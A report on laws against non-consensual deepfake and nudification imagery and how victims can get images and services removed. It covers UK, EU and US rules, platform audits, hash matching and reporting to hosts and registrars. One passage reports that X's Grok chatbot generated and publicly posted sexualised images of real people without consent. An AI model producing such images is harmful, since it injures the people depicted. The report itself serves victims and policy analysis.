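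The UK rules go further, because companies must also prevent people from uploading a reported image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). When ministers announced the change in February, they promised that a victim would have to report an image only once, according to *Non-consensual intimate images*, a summary by the law firm JMW. JMW gives the maximum penalties as 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue or blocking in the UK. A planned register would help companies stop repeat uploads. Kingsley Napley, another law firm, describes a power for ministers to set up a register that gives internet companies information such as hash codes, which let them recognise an image without receiving a copy. Ministers would need further legislation to impose duties connected with the register.

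The start dates need checking before a sender relies on them, because Parliament often passes a duty and leaves ministers to decide when it begins. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. That deadline is separate from the one for answering an individual report.

EU law has no 48-hour rule, but under the Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it fails to act promptly on a sufficiently precise notice about illegal content. This applies to ordinary web hosts as well as social networks. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act has failed the women it should protect, because it relies on victims to find and report the images and its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm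 is on small sites that are often outside the EU.

Shultz and colleagues audited all 720 members of the European Parliament, searching for each name on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked images and similar material. Fifty members, 46 of them women, appeared in deepfake pornography or in association with it. Only eight had live manipulated images on these sites. Another 22 appeared on what they call gateway sites, whose pages put a politician's biography or official portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. These pages contain no intimate image for a notice to remove. For 26 members, search engines still listed records from domains that had gone offline, for example after a seizure. The categories overlap, and a search result under someone's name can persist even if no image of them ever existed, so the figure of 50 measures exposure, not the number of victims with published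 images.

### California's law on suppliers

Of the laws aimed at services, California's Assembly Bill 621 comes closest to giving a service notice legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. State law already allowed people to sue those who made or shared sexual deepfakes of them. AB 621 extended that liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids this conduct, and it also allowed public prosecutors to sue. Statutory damages can reach $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

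The most important provision for intermediaries covers companies that keep a "deepfake pornography service" running. If such a company receives evidence of what its customer does and continues to supply it for 30 days, a court can presume that the company is liable, and the company then has to prove otherwise. A host that could plausibly have pleaded ignorance before the notice now has a dated record and a reason to investigate. Anyone preparing a notice should check the statute for who may send the evidence and what it must contain, because a letter that doesn't meet those requirements may not start the 30 days.

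Thirty days is much longer than the 48 hours within which victims can demand an image's removal. The invented service in the previous section ran for 20 days before each report and returned three days after each removal. If every supplier used the full 30 days, the service would be online for 50 days in every 53, or 94 percent of the time. The law could still do more than a quick image takedown if it leads a payment company to close an account permanently. It is weaker against general-purpose apps, because it targets services whose main purpose is making this material, and many face-swap apps never mention nudity. Public authorities can also approach suppliers without going to court, as San Francisco did when it wrote to Apple and Google about nudification apps.

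### Minnesota's ban and the xAI lawsuit

Minnesota's House File 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, targets the tools themselves. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the law as the first such ban in the country. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it unanimously and that one House member voted against it.

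xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 27 July. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, is a general product rather than a nudification site, and xAI maintains that the tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. The timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the district court refused emergency relief on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The judge's main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed. He also found no irreparable harm, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his view that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state". He did not decide whether the law was likely to be constitutional.

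On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so the judges' view of the free-speech argument is unknown. It is also unclear whether the injunction covers other companies. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI originally asked the district court to bar enforcement against xAI, so the law might still apply to operators outside the case. Until the courts clarify this, a company's lawyers can easily dismiss a notice that relies on Minnesota's ban.

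### The EU ban and the British offence

The EU's ban on nudification systems, part of its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users, so the ban will mostly apply to sellers rather than customers.

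General image generators are not automatically exempt from the EU ban. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they place a system on the market. Whether safeguards are adequate will depend heavily on Commission guidelines, which have been published only in draft and are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

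The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* names national authorities and the Commission's AI Office as the ban's enforcers. People can complain to these authorities or go directly to court. The AI Office has a complaint tool for systems within its remit. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. None of this gives the complainant a deadline for action, and a fine has little effect on an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe.

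The Commission seems to recognise that problem, since on the first day it also formally asked companies that lead users to these tools how they assess and reduce the risk. The requests, made under the Digital Services Act, went to Meta, Google's search engine and the Apple and Google app stores. They are not accusations of a violation, but they can lead to an investigation. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to go further by imposing duties of care on app stores, payment companies, hosts and registrars, and by extending the ban to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

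In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, making it a criminal offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of purported intimate images. That wording seems narrower than the government's factsheet, which refers to any tool that "can generate" them. The difference could decide whether the offence covers an ordinary photo editor that can produce such images but that nobody sells for that purpose.

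Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) confirms that the offences apply to companies as well as individuals, and Kingsley Napley explains that a company can be guilty through the acts of a senior manager. An app store that keeps offering a nudification app after a detailed notice might be supplying it, though this argument is untested. A registrar, by contrast, supplies only a web address. Victims in Britain can now report an operator to police who have instructions on the offence, because the Home Office's police guidance of 15 October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers sections 66I to 66L.

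### Free speech and overbreadth

American courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it targets. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. xAI argues that Minnesota's ban fails because it restricts both content and the tools people use to create it.

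Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, makes the same objection while condemning nudification apps. He compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020 because it was narrow. That law applied only to intentional sharing without consent, defined the images precisely, and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, journalism and scientific research. The 2026 ban instead covers tools based on what they let people make, so developers could not lawfully offer them in Minnesota even to an adult who wants a nude picture of herself or a film studio with a signed agreement from its actor.

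The state answers that the law is narrowly tailored to nonconsensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). It has also pointed to what it calls a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine. Masnick responds convincingly that federal and state law already prohibit that material and that the ban is not limited to images of minors.

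A better, practical defence of the ban is that a consent exception could become a box that every customer ticks, since none of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined checked for consent. This supports requiring the operator to prove consent, as the EU's definition seems to do, but it doesn't justify banning images to which the person shown has verifiably agreed. Minnesota's legislature could probably fix much of the problem by adding a strict consent exception and a few exemptions like those in the older law.

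AB 621 is less vulnerable to the overbreadth objection because it builds on a law about nonconsensual images and requires knowledge or recklessness. Its weak point is more likely to be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online companies from most state claims over material that others provide. A host could argue that this protection covers its customer's images. A prosecutor could reply that the claim concerns the host's own decision to keep doing business with a service after seeing the evidence.

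Section 3 of the Take It Down Act may also lead platforms to remove lawful images. A platform that removes a picture in good faith has legal protection even if the request was wrong, while one that keeps an unlawful picture risks a penalty. Before the Act passed, civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use it to silence critics or remove lawful adult material. Unlike the copyright notice process, the Act gives uploaders no formal way to object.

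A counter-notice would protect lawful speech with little added harm to victims, because a platform could still take an image down within 48 hours and restore it later if the uploader proved that the request was false. Supporters of a process without counter-notices can argue that an image does harm in its first hours online, and that the signature, contact details and good-faith statement make a false request traceable.

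## Getting a reported image removed

When someone publishes a sexual image of a person without her consent, she usually has to do most of the work of getting it removed. She has to find the copies, save evidence, choose a form, wait, challenge any refusal and check whether the image comes back. The Take It Down Act sets a deadline only for the platform's part of this process.

### Finding copies and saving evidence

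Many victims first hear of an image from a friend or a stranger, or find it in a search. Harlan, Jo and Crockett warn in *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard study of how seven large platforms handle reports of such images, that a victim's own searches for more copies can register as interest and push the image higher in results. If an abusive partner has put monitoring software on her phone, he may also see her searches. A friend searching on another device avoids the monitoring and spares her from looking at the pictures.

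A victim should save evidence before sending any report, because removing the image also destroys the proof that it was there. She needs the page address, the account name, the date and a screenshot, and later the time she sent each request. A watermark or referral link may identify the nudification service. If the person shown is under 18, saving the picture can itself be a crime, so it is safer to note the address and account and go to the police or a child-protection hotline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a separate removal service for images of minors, according to the California broadcaster KION.

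Reporting every known copy at about the same time also helps. Harlan and colleagues point out that a perpetrator who learns of the victim's efforts to remove an image can quickly make and post new versions from the same photograph.

### Choosing a form

A victim may have five different ways to act against the same picture.

| Route | What she has to supply | What it can achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
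| Platform's own nudity or privacy policy | A link and a short explanation; details vary | Removal, sometimes suspension of the account | No legal deadline |
| Take It Down request | The signed statement that the Act requires | Removal of the image and known identical copies within 48 hours | Applies only to covered platforms |
| Copyright notice | Name, postal address, link to the original, signature | Removal, sometimes suspension of the account | Only the copyright owner can send one, and the poster may receive her details |
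| Request to a search engine | For Google, confirmation that the image is intimate, nonconsensual and not something she is currently paid for | The page stops appearing in results | The image stays on the site |
| Hash registration | A copy of the image | Participating companies can block matching uploads | Altered and new images get through |

In the United States, a request under the Take It Down Act is normally the best first choice, because it comes with a deadline and a penalty. The form can be hard to find. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report synthetic intimate imagery on all but Apple's App Store. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and required a login, while Snap had no option specific to deepfakes. X showed the option to report under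 the Act only after the user chose "Private or non consensual content".

Platforms also use different labels for this material, and Harlan and colleagues cite a Center for Democracy and Technology count of 31 terms across eight platforms. If a form doesn't mention AI, she can still use its option for intimate images shared without consent, since the Act covers both kinds. According to the National Law Review's summary, the FTC's compliance guidance urges platforms to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request a tracking number, which is worth keeping.

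The Act doesn't require platforms to offer a standard appeal, so a victim whose request fails may have nobody at the company to turn to. After 48 hours she can complain to the FTC. According to an FTC transcript, the agency asks which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened when she reported it, and one complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform. A complaint may help the agency build a case, but the FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove the pictures.

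Harlan and colleagues found that reporting an image can hide it from the person who reported it while everyone else still sees it. Anyone who reports an image should therefore check that it is gone by looking again while logged out or asking a friend to look.

### Two forms for the same picture

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of reporting form affects removal on X. They generated nude images of five women who do not exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, making 50 posts. The researchers then posed as the women shown and reported each post separately. They reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts under X's non-consensual nudity policy, and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium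 Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires websites to act on valid copyright notices. They monitored the posts for 21 days.

| | Copyright reports | Nudity-policy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 25 | 25 |
| Age of the posts when reported | 17–19 days | 10–12 days |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Mean time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Action against the five accounts | All temporarily suspended | None |
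| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X took down the first image about 13 hours after the copyright report and the last within 25 hours. It did not respond to the nudity reports.

X could still have acted on some such reports, even though all 25 failed. If each report had the same independent chance p of success, the probability that all 25 would fail is (1 − p)^25. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11 percent, so any higher true removal rate would have produced 25 failures less than 5 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the true rate for the copyright reports was probably at least 89 percent.

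The reports were not fully independent. They covered only five pictures, and X removed all the copies of each picture reported for copyright within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled them as a batch. If reports about the same picture succeed or fail together, the audit has only five results for each form, and the upper bound on the nudity-policy rate rises to about 45 percent. The difference between the forms is still unlikely to be due to chance. If five of the ten batches were going to succeed whichever form the researchers used, the chance that those five would all be the copyright batches is 1 in 252.

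Li attributes the result to legal pressure, telling the University of Michigan's news service that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Another possible explanation is that a copyright claim is easier to check. It comes with a link to the original, while X has allowed consensual adult nudity since January 2024 and can't tell from a picture whether the person agreed. The copyright message was also longer, because X had rejected a brief one in an earlier trial. But a claim that is hard to check should lead to questions or a refusal, and X sent neither, so Li's explanation fits better.

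The audit tested one platform, X, in 2024, using new accounts with almost no followers and pictures of young white women only. X might have treated a widely shared post or an established account differently. The audit also predates the 48-hour duty, so it cannot show how X handles a Take It Down request today. But it shows that a company can publish a policy and a working form and then do nothing with the reports. Indicator's finding that nearly every platform has a form is therefore weak evidence that victims get their images removed.

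### Copyright notices away from X

The same research group found copyright notices much less effective on other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown requests, and checked each day whether the reported pages still loaded and whether Google still listed them. For non-commercial material (private images rather than a performer's paid work), the median page took more than 45 days to disappear from its host. Only 5.39 percent disappeared within 48 hours, but Google removed more than half of the reported pages from its search results in the same 48 hours.

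Lumen gets its requests from large companies such as Google, so the 45 days are often counted from a notice to Google. The victim may have written to the website weeks earlier or not at all, so the figure is not purely the website's response time. Still, these reports most often concerned smaller websites, so X's speed is a poor guide to what a copyright notice will do elsewhere.

Copyright notices are also poorly suited to removing these images. According to the first version of the study, the person who took a picture normally owns the rights to it, and in some cases that is the abuser. A notice covers only the copy it names, and the person who posted the image receives the sender's name and address. If a woman took the selfie that was used to make an AI nude, she owns the rights to the selfie, but how far those rights extend to the altered picture is unsettled. If she didn't take the original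 photograph, she would be signing a false statement by sending a notice. A copyright notice makes most sense when she took the photograph, the site is in the United States and the poster already knows who she is and where she lives.

### Checks since May 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the X audit since the 48-hour duty began. Indicator checked forms but did not measure removals. Harlan and colleagues' walkthrough, finished in May, examined how the process is designed. In November, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of image generation on X, still cited the 2024 audit as evidence of how X handles these reports.

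Repeating the test would be awkward because a valid request needs a signature and a good-faith statement. A fictional woman can't sign, and a volunteer who agreed to the posting can't honestly call the image nonconsensual. Victim-support charities could avoid the problem by logging real requests and their results. Platforms could also publish their own figures, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged on the day the duty began, but the Act doesn't require them to.

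### What a delay costs

The best evidence on delay comes from Truong and colleagues, who used the EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. They estimated that in 2024 the average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These figures cover all kinds of illegal content, and the mix differs greatly between platforms. About 92 percent of the YouTube records are copyright cases, so its average is a poor guide to how long intimate images stay up. The only figure specifically for nonconsensual intimate images is TikTok's, an average of 6 days across 12,271 decisions. Truong and colleagues left out X because its entries showed suspicious patterns.

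They then simulated how such delays affect the spread of a post. Their model has about 10,000 accounts, connected in the pattern of real Twitter followers. At each step, a simulated user may post something new, reshare a post from the feed or do nothing. Users prefer to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. Some posts are illegal, and each of these has a fixed chance of removal at every step. Once removed, a post disappears from every feed. The chance of removal is 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the average delay before removal, so a longer delay means a smaller chance. The researchers ran the model 70 times without removals and 70 times for each setting with removals, and compared how many users saw illegal posts and how often.

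| Average time from posting to removal | Effect compared with no removal |
|---|---|
| Under 9 hours | Illegal posts in feeds, views and people reached all fall by about 95–100% |
| 1 day | Views and people reached fall by about 60% |
| More than 46 days | Almost no reduction in the share of illegal posts in feeds |

In the model, a platform that took the full 48 hours allowed to remove an immediately reported post would reduce its views by less than 60 percent. The curve is still steep at that point, so removing the post sooner would prevent substantially more views.

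The model's numbers apply only roughly to sexual images of private people. It assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, and it leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow. It also counts every view equally, while a victim may care most about whether her classmates or employer see the picture. It doesn't cover search, where an image posted months ago can still appear under her name. Removal after 46 days can therefore be well worth it to her, even if it would have no effect on views in the simulation.

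### How hash matching works

A victim who reports copies one at a time cannot keep up with someone who keeps uploading them. Hash matching lets a platform recognise an image that a victim has already identified. The best-known service for adults is StopNCII, a free tool operated by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline. According to the FTC's instructions for victims, the victim opens a case and selects the picture on their phone or computer. StopNCII turns it into a hash, a string of digits that works like a fingerprint, and shares the hash but not the picture with participating platforms, which scan for matches and block the image. Harlan and colleagues list Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X as partners.

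A fingerprint can survive small changes to a picture. In a simplified version, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits. Saving the picture at a lower quality leaves most of the bright squares bright, so the old and new fingerprints differ in only a few places. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. The platform picks a limit, say ten differences, and treats pictures with fewer as the same.

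Allowing more digits to differ between matching hashes catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures. If the digits of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a platform that checked every upload against a list of one million hashes would wrongly match about one upload in a hundred. Longer hashes make false matches much rarer, but the trade-off remains. Li and colleagues note in their X audit that edited versions can get past even perceptual hashing.

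Newly generated images are harder to match than edited ones. If a customer runs the same photograph through a nudification service again, the model generates another body and perhaps another pose. The new image may share little with the registered one except the face, so the fingerprints won't match. Victims also can't register a picture they don't have, and companies that aren't taking part don't check the list of fingerprints. Indicator adds that much of this material circulates in private groups as disappearing messages, which victims cannot see.

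Hash matching is still worth using because many reposts are unaltered copies. In trials before the X audit, Li and colleagues reported one copy of a picture, and X left its duplicates online even when the same account had posted both. Under the new US rules, a victim shouldn't have to report identical copies on the same platform separately. The FTC also encourages platforms to stop removed images from returning, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Unlike a request to a single platform, StopNCII can extend that protection to other participating companies.

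### The work left to victims

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims about reporting for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and found the process hostile, opaque and ineffective. Victims had to fit complicated abuse into narrow categories on forms, and platforms answered inconsistently. The platform also holds the evidence, decides whether a violation occurred and carries out any removal. Thirteen interviews can't establish how often reports fail, but they help explain why some victims give up.

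Harlan and colleagues cite research by Refuge, a British domestic-abuse charity, in which 95 percent of the survivors interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms had responded. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a study in which volunteers struggled with the reporting process even without a victim's distress. It also notes that most victims do not go to the police. Indicator describes a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free official forms down the search results.

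The 48-hour rule shortens the wait for each request but does little to reduce the number of requests. Li told Hindi that victims still have to search, document, report and monitor, then repeat it all when the image turns up on another website. Some of this work would be easy to cut. Platforms could share one form, so that a single signed statement reached all of them, and offer to register the image with StopNCII at the same time.

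Charities can do much of the rest if the victim authorises them to act for her. This also spares her from looking at the images again, which Harlan and colleagues describe as one of the most harmful parts of reporting.

### Wrongful removals

The X audit is also evidence that false notices work. X honoured all 25 copyright reports, which came from invented people at randomly generated addresses, and suspended the accounts that had posted the pictures. Someone trying to silence an adult performer could file the same kind of report. The sample is small and concerns copyright, and nobody has measured how often people abuse the Take It Down process.

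Truong and colleagues cite figures from The Future of Free Speech, a research project, which tracked comments disappearing from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of those comments were legal. But the count includes comments deleted by the people who posted them, and a platform may remove legal comments that break its own rules. The figures therefore can't be used as an error rate for platforms, still less for requests about nude images.

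The Act's incentives are a stronger reason for concern, because they favour removal in doubtful cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she worries most about misuse against trans people, sex workers and political speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, objected that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove content, partly because they had no time to wait for a judge to decide whether it was illegal.

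Harlan and colleagues also favour removing the image first and reviewing the case afterwards. This is persuasive for nude images, because a reviewer often can't tell from the image whether the person consented. The argument doesn't justify penalising the uploader before the review. A platform could hide the image at once but wait for the review before suspending the account, which would protect a performer's income from a single false report.

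### Why the generator keeps running

Faster removal would make the images less useful to people who want to humiliate someone publicly. It would also take down the watermarks and referral links that advertise nudification services sooner. But after an image is removed, the operator still has a web address, a host, a payment account, a model and perhaps the victim's photograph.

Even if every platform removed every image as soon as it appeared, a customer could still buy another for about 31 US cents. Deleting posts from the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied would not remove the thousands of specially adapted models its members share.

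The problem remains even when one company controls both the generator and the platform. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which Grok, X's built-in chatbot, had generated an image. About 3 percent contained sexualised images of real people made without consent, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. Grok posts its images as public replies, so creation and publication happen in one step. Some edits put the person in swimwear or more revealing clothes, and a picture without nudity may not qualify for a Take It Down request.

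A victim can ask X to delete a Grok reply containing her image, but another user can ask Grok for a similar picture a minute later. If the image came from a separate nudification site, the platform that receives her request usually doesn't control the generator, so a complaint about the service has to go to the companies that keep the site online.

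## Reporting a service to its hosts and domain registrar

A nudification site rarely names the companies that keep it online, so anyone who wants to report it has to look them up. Public records provide most of this information. A domain name's registration record, known as a WHOIS record, lists the registrar and the registration date. Domain name system (DNS) records link the name to a computer's numeric address, and looking up that address shows whose network the computer is on. Free websites do these lookups without the user having to open the nudification site.

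For a simple site, the host is the company that owns the network the site's IP address belongs to. Most nudification sites use a content delivery network, so that network's IP address appears in place of the host's. Cloudflare, whose network most of these sites use, says in *Our approach to abuse* that when its address appears in the records, it very probably only protects and relays the site.

| Company | How to find it | What it can switch off | What the operator still has |
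|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The registration record | The domain name, for every visitor | The site's files and software |
| Content delivery network | The owner of the numeric address in the DNS record | Its own protection and relaying; it can also show visitors a warning page | The host and the domain name |
| Host | The same lookup if no network stands in front; otherwise by asking the network | The site's files and software | The domain name, which can point to a new host |

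Only the registrar can disable a site's address. If an operator changes hosts or delivery networks, customers may notice only a short outage. About half of the visits to the largest sites in ISD's survey were direct, so losing the address probably hurts an operator more than losing a server. But a registrar cannot suspend just part of a domain, so suspension suits a site dedicated to nudification much better than a general image editor with one abusive feature.

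### How Cloudflare handles a complaint

When Cloudflare receives a report about a site whose traffic it only relays, it normally forwards the complaint to the site's operator and host instead of removing anything. It gives the host the site's real IP address so the host can identify the customer. Depending on the type of complaint, it also gives the reporter details for following up. Cloudflare reasons that it can't delete files stored on the host's computers, but the host can.

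Forwarding a report to the service's operator can be risky for a victim, because the operator may learn who sent it. For some categories of report, Cloudflare lets the reporter ask it not to contact the operator. A charity could also send the report on the victim's behalf.

A complaint sent to Cloudflare may not reach the host. Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* describes sending reports to the domain's owner or the owner's abuse contact, and to the host if the owner doesn't provide or monitor an abuse contact. It is therefore better to write to the host directly once its name is known, and to record the date, so that a slow reply from the host isn't mistaken for a delay in forwarding the report.

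Cloudflare sells hosting as well as relaying, and it follows different rules for sites it hosts. It may remove hosted content that is illegal, harmful or violates other people's rights. A reporter can't easily tell whether Cloudflare hosts a site or only relays its traffic, but Cloudflare checks whether the site uses its hosting products when it processes a report. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* gives the results for content it hosted between July and December 2025.

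| Type of report | Received | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensual sexual imagery | 195 | 74 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 182 | 77 |
| Copyright | 121,681 | 67,941 |
| Phishing | 258,592 | 177,864 |

Cloudflare or its customers acted on 38 percent of the reports about nonconsensual sexual imagery. This is not a compliance rate, because the total includes reports that were incomplete, invalid or about content already dealt with. Copyright owners use the process far more than victims do. Cloudflare received more than 600 copyright complaints for each report about this imagery. The table leaves out complaints about relayed sites, so it doesn't show how many people have reported nudification services to Cloudflare.

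### What the providers' rules cover

Vercel, a US company that hosts and delivers websites, forbids customers to share or threaten to share nonconsensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes. That rule applies more clearly to a site that displays such images than to a generator whose output stays private. Two broader clauses in Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* cover most of what the rule misses, by forbidding customers to enable sexually exploitative or abusive conduct or to facilitate illegal services. Vercel can suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer. A notice reporting a service to Vercel should cite these two clauses as well as the one about deepfakes.

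An archived version of Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* is broader. It bars customers from using Google's computers for any unlawful or invasive purpose and gives nonconsensual explicit imagery as an example, so it more clearly covers a service that generates such images.

Some hosts have written rules that resemble the Take It Down Act. In its *NCIVD Notice and Takedown Policy*, the hosting company Reflected commits to removing intimate images within 48 hours and making reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The 48 hours start once Reflected decides a request is valid, so removal could take much longer than the Act allows. The policy deals with published images, so a complainant who wants Reflected to drop a nudification service would need to rely on the company's other terms.

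Registrars have weaker obligations. Their contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, requires them to publish an abuse contact and take "reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately", according to ICANN's *Registrar Abuse Reports*. An appropriate response does not have to include suspending the domain. Cloudflare, which is also a registrar, acts against phishing and similar technical abuse on the names it registers, but argues that registrars are badly placed to deal with website content.

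CPH (2021), a group representing registrars and registries, warns in its guide to reporting abuse that a registrar probably won't act if it can't verify the abuse or if the abuse falls outside its policy. CPH asks reporters for their full contact details, the domain's age, whether they have already written to the host, and what the host replied. Where applicable, it also asks whether they would indemnify the registrar, meaning cover its losses if the suspension turned out to be wrong, which few victims could safely promise to do.

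The reporter's location can matter too. Namecheap's *How and where can I file abuse complaints?* asks people reporting phishing for their country, device and browser, because a site may show different pages to different visitors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that 11 of the nudification sites the city first sued have shut down "at least in California". A reporter and an abuse team in different places might therefore get different results when they open one of those sites.

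A good service notice therefore includes:

- the domain name and the exact pages that offer undressing, with dated screenshots;
- the country and device from which the reporter saw them;
- the clause of the provider's policy that the service breaks;
- any earlier complaint to another provider, and the reply;
- other domains that seem to belong to the same operator, with the evidence.

The screenshots should show the advertising and never a victim's picture. Uploading a real person's photo to prove what the site does would create another abusive image.

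The notice should also explain how the parts of the service fit together, because each provider sees only its own part. Moore and Clayton describe a phishing gang whose registrars saw only meaningless domain names. The gang's hosts found no copy of a bank's website, because the hijacked machines only passed traffic to a hidden server. Austria's domain registry initially refused to remove the gang's names. A nudification service can be just as fragmented. Its registrar sees a name and its host sees some web pages, while a rented image model may run on a third company's computers.

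### How few companies the sites depend on

ISD's automated survey in March 2026 collected registration records, DNS records, security certificates and other public data for the 181 nudification sites it studied. Cloudflare protected 104 of the sites and relayed their traffic, and Vercel delivered another 28, so nearly three-quarters depended on one of these two companies. Namecheap was the registrar for 65 sites, while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar business each registered about 12 percent. A privacy service hid the owner in the registration records of 144 sites (80 percent).

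Indicator found a similar pattern in an earlier sample. Lakatos and Mantzarlis inspected the source code of 85 sites in 2025 and concluded that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, or 73 percent. ISD and Indicator name different pairs of companies, but Vercel runs on Amazon's computers, so some of the sites that Indicator attributed to Amazon may be ones that ISD would have attributed to Vercel. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that five of ten leading services used Cloudflare in late 2025, which suggests that the largest sites rely on it about as much as smaller ones do.

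The concentration partly reflects how common these companies are across the web. Cloudflare said in 2022 that it served more than 20 percent of the web, and most of its customers pay nothing. Nudification sites use Cloudflare far more often than the average website does, but its large share of these sites doesn't mean it seeks their business.

ISD infers from the figures that a few decisions by companies such as Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a large part of the trade. But many of the sites use the same standard web software, which an operator can quickly install with another provider, so ISD expects lasting results only if providers act together.

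Cloudflare relays the most sites, 104, but has the least power to take them offline. If it stopped relaying them, the operators could connect them to another network or directly to visitors. Namecheap has fewer sites, but suspending its 65 domain names would take away the addresses that customers know.

The case for including Google on ISD's list is weaker still. Its free certificates, which let browsers make a secure connection, appear on 58 percent of the sites, but another free supplier can issue a replacement automatically. Cloudflare's share is also 58 percent, and because Cloudflare gets many of its customers' certificates from Google, both figures may largely describe the same sites. Google's tag manager, a tool for handling visitor-tracking code, appears on 93 sites. Without it, an operator would lose some statistics and advertising data, but the site would keep working.

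ISD doesn't report how many sites use both Cloudflare and Namecheap. If sites chose the two independently, about 132 of the 181 would use at least one of them, so joint action would reach more sites than either company could alone. Many operators would also lose both their domain name and Cloudflare's relay.

The second reading is based on the software that ISD detected. ISD didn't measure how long any operator took to return, and copying web pages is only part of restoring a service. The operator may also have to restore customer accounts and image credits, reconnect the payment system and find a host that will accept the business. Losing one supplier can sometimes end a site. MrDeepFakes, whose closure Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, blamed a provider's withdrawal in its farewell message.

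### One operator, many domains

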